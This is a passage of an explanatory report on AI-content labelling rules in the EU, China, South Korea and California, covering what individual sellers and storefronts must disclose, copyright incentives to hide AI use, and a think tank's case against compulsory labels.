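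An individual seller can be a deployer, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional. A storefront that only distributes other people's work is not a deployer, though the Commission encourages it to preserve labels. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

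Most AI content in games and novels seems to fall outside the labelling duty. Content counts as a deep fake only if it resembles something that exists or plausibly could exist, and falsely appears authentic. The guidelines exclude invented forests and castles in video games, AI-generated fantasy novels, and AI voices for fictional characters if nobody is misled about who is speaking. Steam's rule covers such castles and voices, so it requires much more of developers than EU law does.

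A game with a realistic AI copy of a real footballer would need a label, but a lighter one, because the label on an evidently creative work must not spoil people's enjoyment of it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) suggests putting the label in the description or credits, or on the packaging of a physical copy. The code is voluntary, but Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board judged it adequate in July 2026, so companies can use it to show that they comply.

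Non-fiction is treated differently. The European Commission gives the example of a self-published, AI-generated book about climate change, which the author must label if no competent person has reviewed it. Correcting the grammar doesn't remove this duty, but it no longer applies if somebody with relevant knowledge checks the facts and a named person takes editorial responsibility.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small businesses it is whichever is lower. A seller with a turnover of €20,000 therefore faces a fine of at most €600. If the authorities checked one such seller in 50, that fine would deter only lies that earn the seller less than €12.

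The code may help storefronts more than the fines do. AI companies that sign it must make their watermark checkers work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared service. Storefronts might then no longer need separate access to every company's checker. According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content*, dividing liability along the supply chain could be difficult if somebody has removed a file's marks.

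China's rules apply more directly to individual sellers. Since 1 September 2025, people who publish AI-generated content on online platforms have had to declare it, according to AGORA's translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The measures cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, with no exception for fiction or art. AI services must add hidden labels to their files and, in many cases, visible ones.

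Chinese platforms must also check each file, and the wording of the label depends on the evidence:

- If the file's hidden data identifies it as AI-generated, the platform says that it is.
- If only the user says so, the platform says that it might be.
- If the platform finds other traces of AI, it says that it suspects AI use.

Steam's label makes no such distinction between a fact, a claim and a suspicion. The measures leave penalties to other laws, but platforms impose their own. Red Hot Cyber reports that these include removal, reduced traffic and account bans, and that the video app Douyin has suspended the earnings of people who didn't label AI content. It is uncertain how far the measures apply to a shop that sells finished games. App stores have a separate duty to ask whether an app provides generative AI services, but not whether its pictures were made with AI.

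South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to companies that develop AI or offer AI services, so it mostly doesn't cover creators. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that someone who makes YouTube videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user and has no duty to label them, and that a film studio using AI effects has no such duty either. A game company does have a labelling duty if its game generates content live. It must tell players which characters are AI, either in the character's name or at the start of a conversation. Fines can reach 30 million won (about $20,400), but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year, according to PetaPixel's *South Korea’s Landmark Laws Require Labels on AI-Generated Content* (2026).

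California puts its duties on technology companies. Since August 2026, providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users have had to offer a free tool for detecting their own images, video and audio. From 1 January 2027, large social networks, file-sharing sites, messaging services and search engines must show users any standard provenance data attached to a file. They must not knowingly remove that data, under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). The definition of a large platform in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) doesn't mention shops, though a storefront that also hosts free downloads might count as a file-sharing site. Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

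| Law | AI companies | Platforms | Individual sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Must mark output so that software can detect it | No duty under Article 50 for only distributing content | Must label deep fakes and some unreviewed texts, with a lighter duty for creative works |
| China | Must add hidden labels, and often visible ones | Must check files and add labels | Must declare AI content they publish on platforms |
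| South Korea | Must notify users and label output | No duty for only distributing content | No duty for using AI output, but live AI in a game counts as a service |
| California | Large providers must mark output and offer a detection tool | Some large platforms must show provenance data from 2027 | No duty |

Copyright law can work against all of these rules. In the United States, material that AI generated without human authorship has no copyright protection, so a creator who admits to using AI may lose the right to stop others from copying that material. *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship* identifies this as a reason to conceal AI use and suggests reversing the incentive. If a company hid the AI-generated parts of a work and claimed copyright in all of it, a court could refuse to enforce its rights even in the human-made parts. This would deter a film studio more than a bulk uploader, who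 is unlikely to sue anyone for copying.

### The case against compulsory labels

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, opposes laws that require labels on all AI-generated content. Its *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024) argues that such laws would be impractical because content is so varied, people can tamper with the labels, and countries set different requirements. It adds that labels wouldn't solve the problems that worry politicians most: disinformation, copyright violations and harmful deepfakes. It recommends voluntary provenance labels for all content, better public education, and separate measures against each harm.

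Tampering is a strong objection, but mainly to watermarks. A storefront's disclosure rule also relies on a signed declaration, which stays on record after someone removes the watermark from a file, and the storefront can withhold payment from a seller who lied.

ITIF's list of harms also leaves out buyers who want to know whether a person made a book. Noti-Victor bases the case for disclosure on that interest, which a label can serve even if it does nothing about disinformation. Supporters of ITIF could reply that certificates already serve these buyers without forcing anyone to declare anything. That is a reasonable answer for books, where a certificate exists, but a weaker one for a game whose developer bought art from dozens of strangers and couldn't honestly certify any of it.

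Voluntary labels for all content would help human artists who want to prove how they worked, but AI users would have little reason to adopt them. ITIF's preference for separate measures is more persuasive where the harm is careless bulk uploading, because a storefront can limit uploads or verify accounts without knowing whether a work was made with AI.

The laws passed since 2024 support ITIF's warning about conflicting requirements. A fantasy game with AI-painted castles needs no label under EU, South Korean or Californian law, but its developer may have to declare that the castles are AI-generated when posting a trailer on a Chinese video site. South Korean start-ups have complained that even their country's narrower rules go too far, PetaPixel reported. A storefront could spare small developers some of this work by asking detailed questions once and showing each country's buyers the label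 their law requires.
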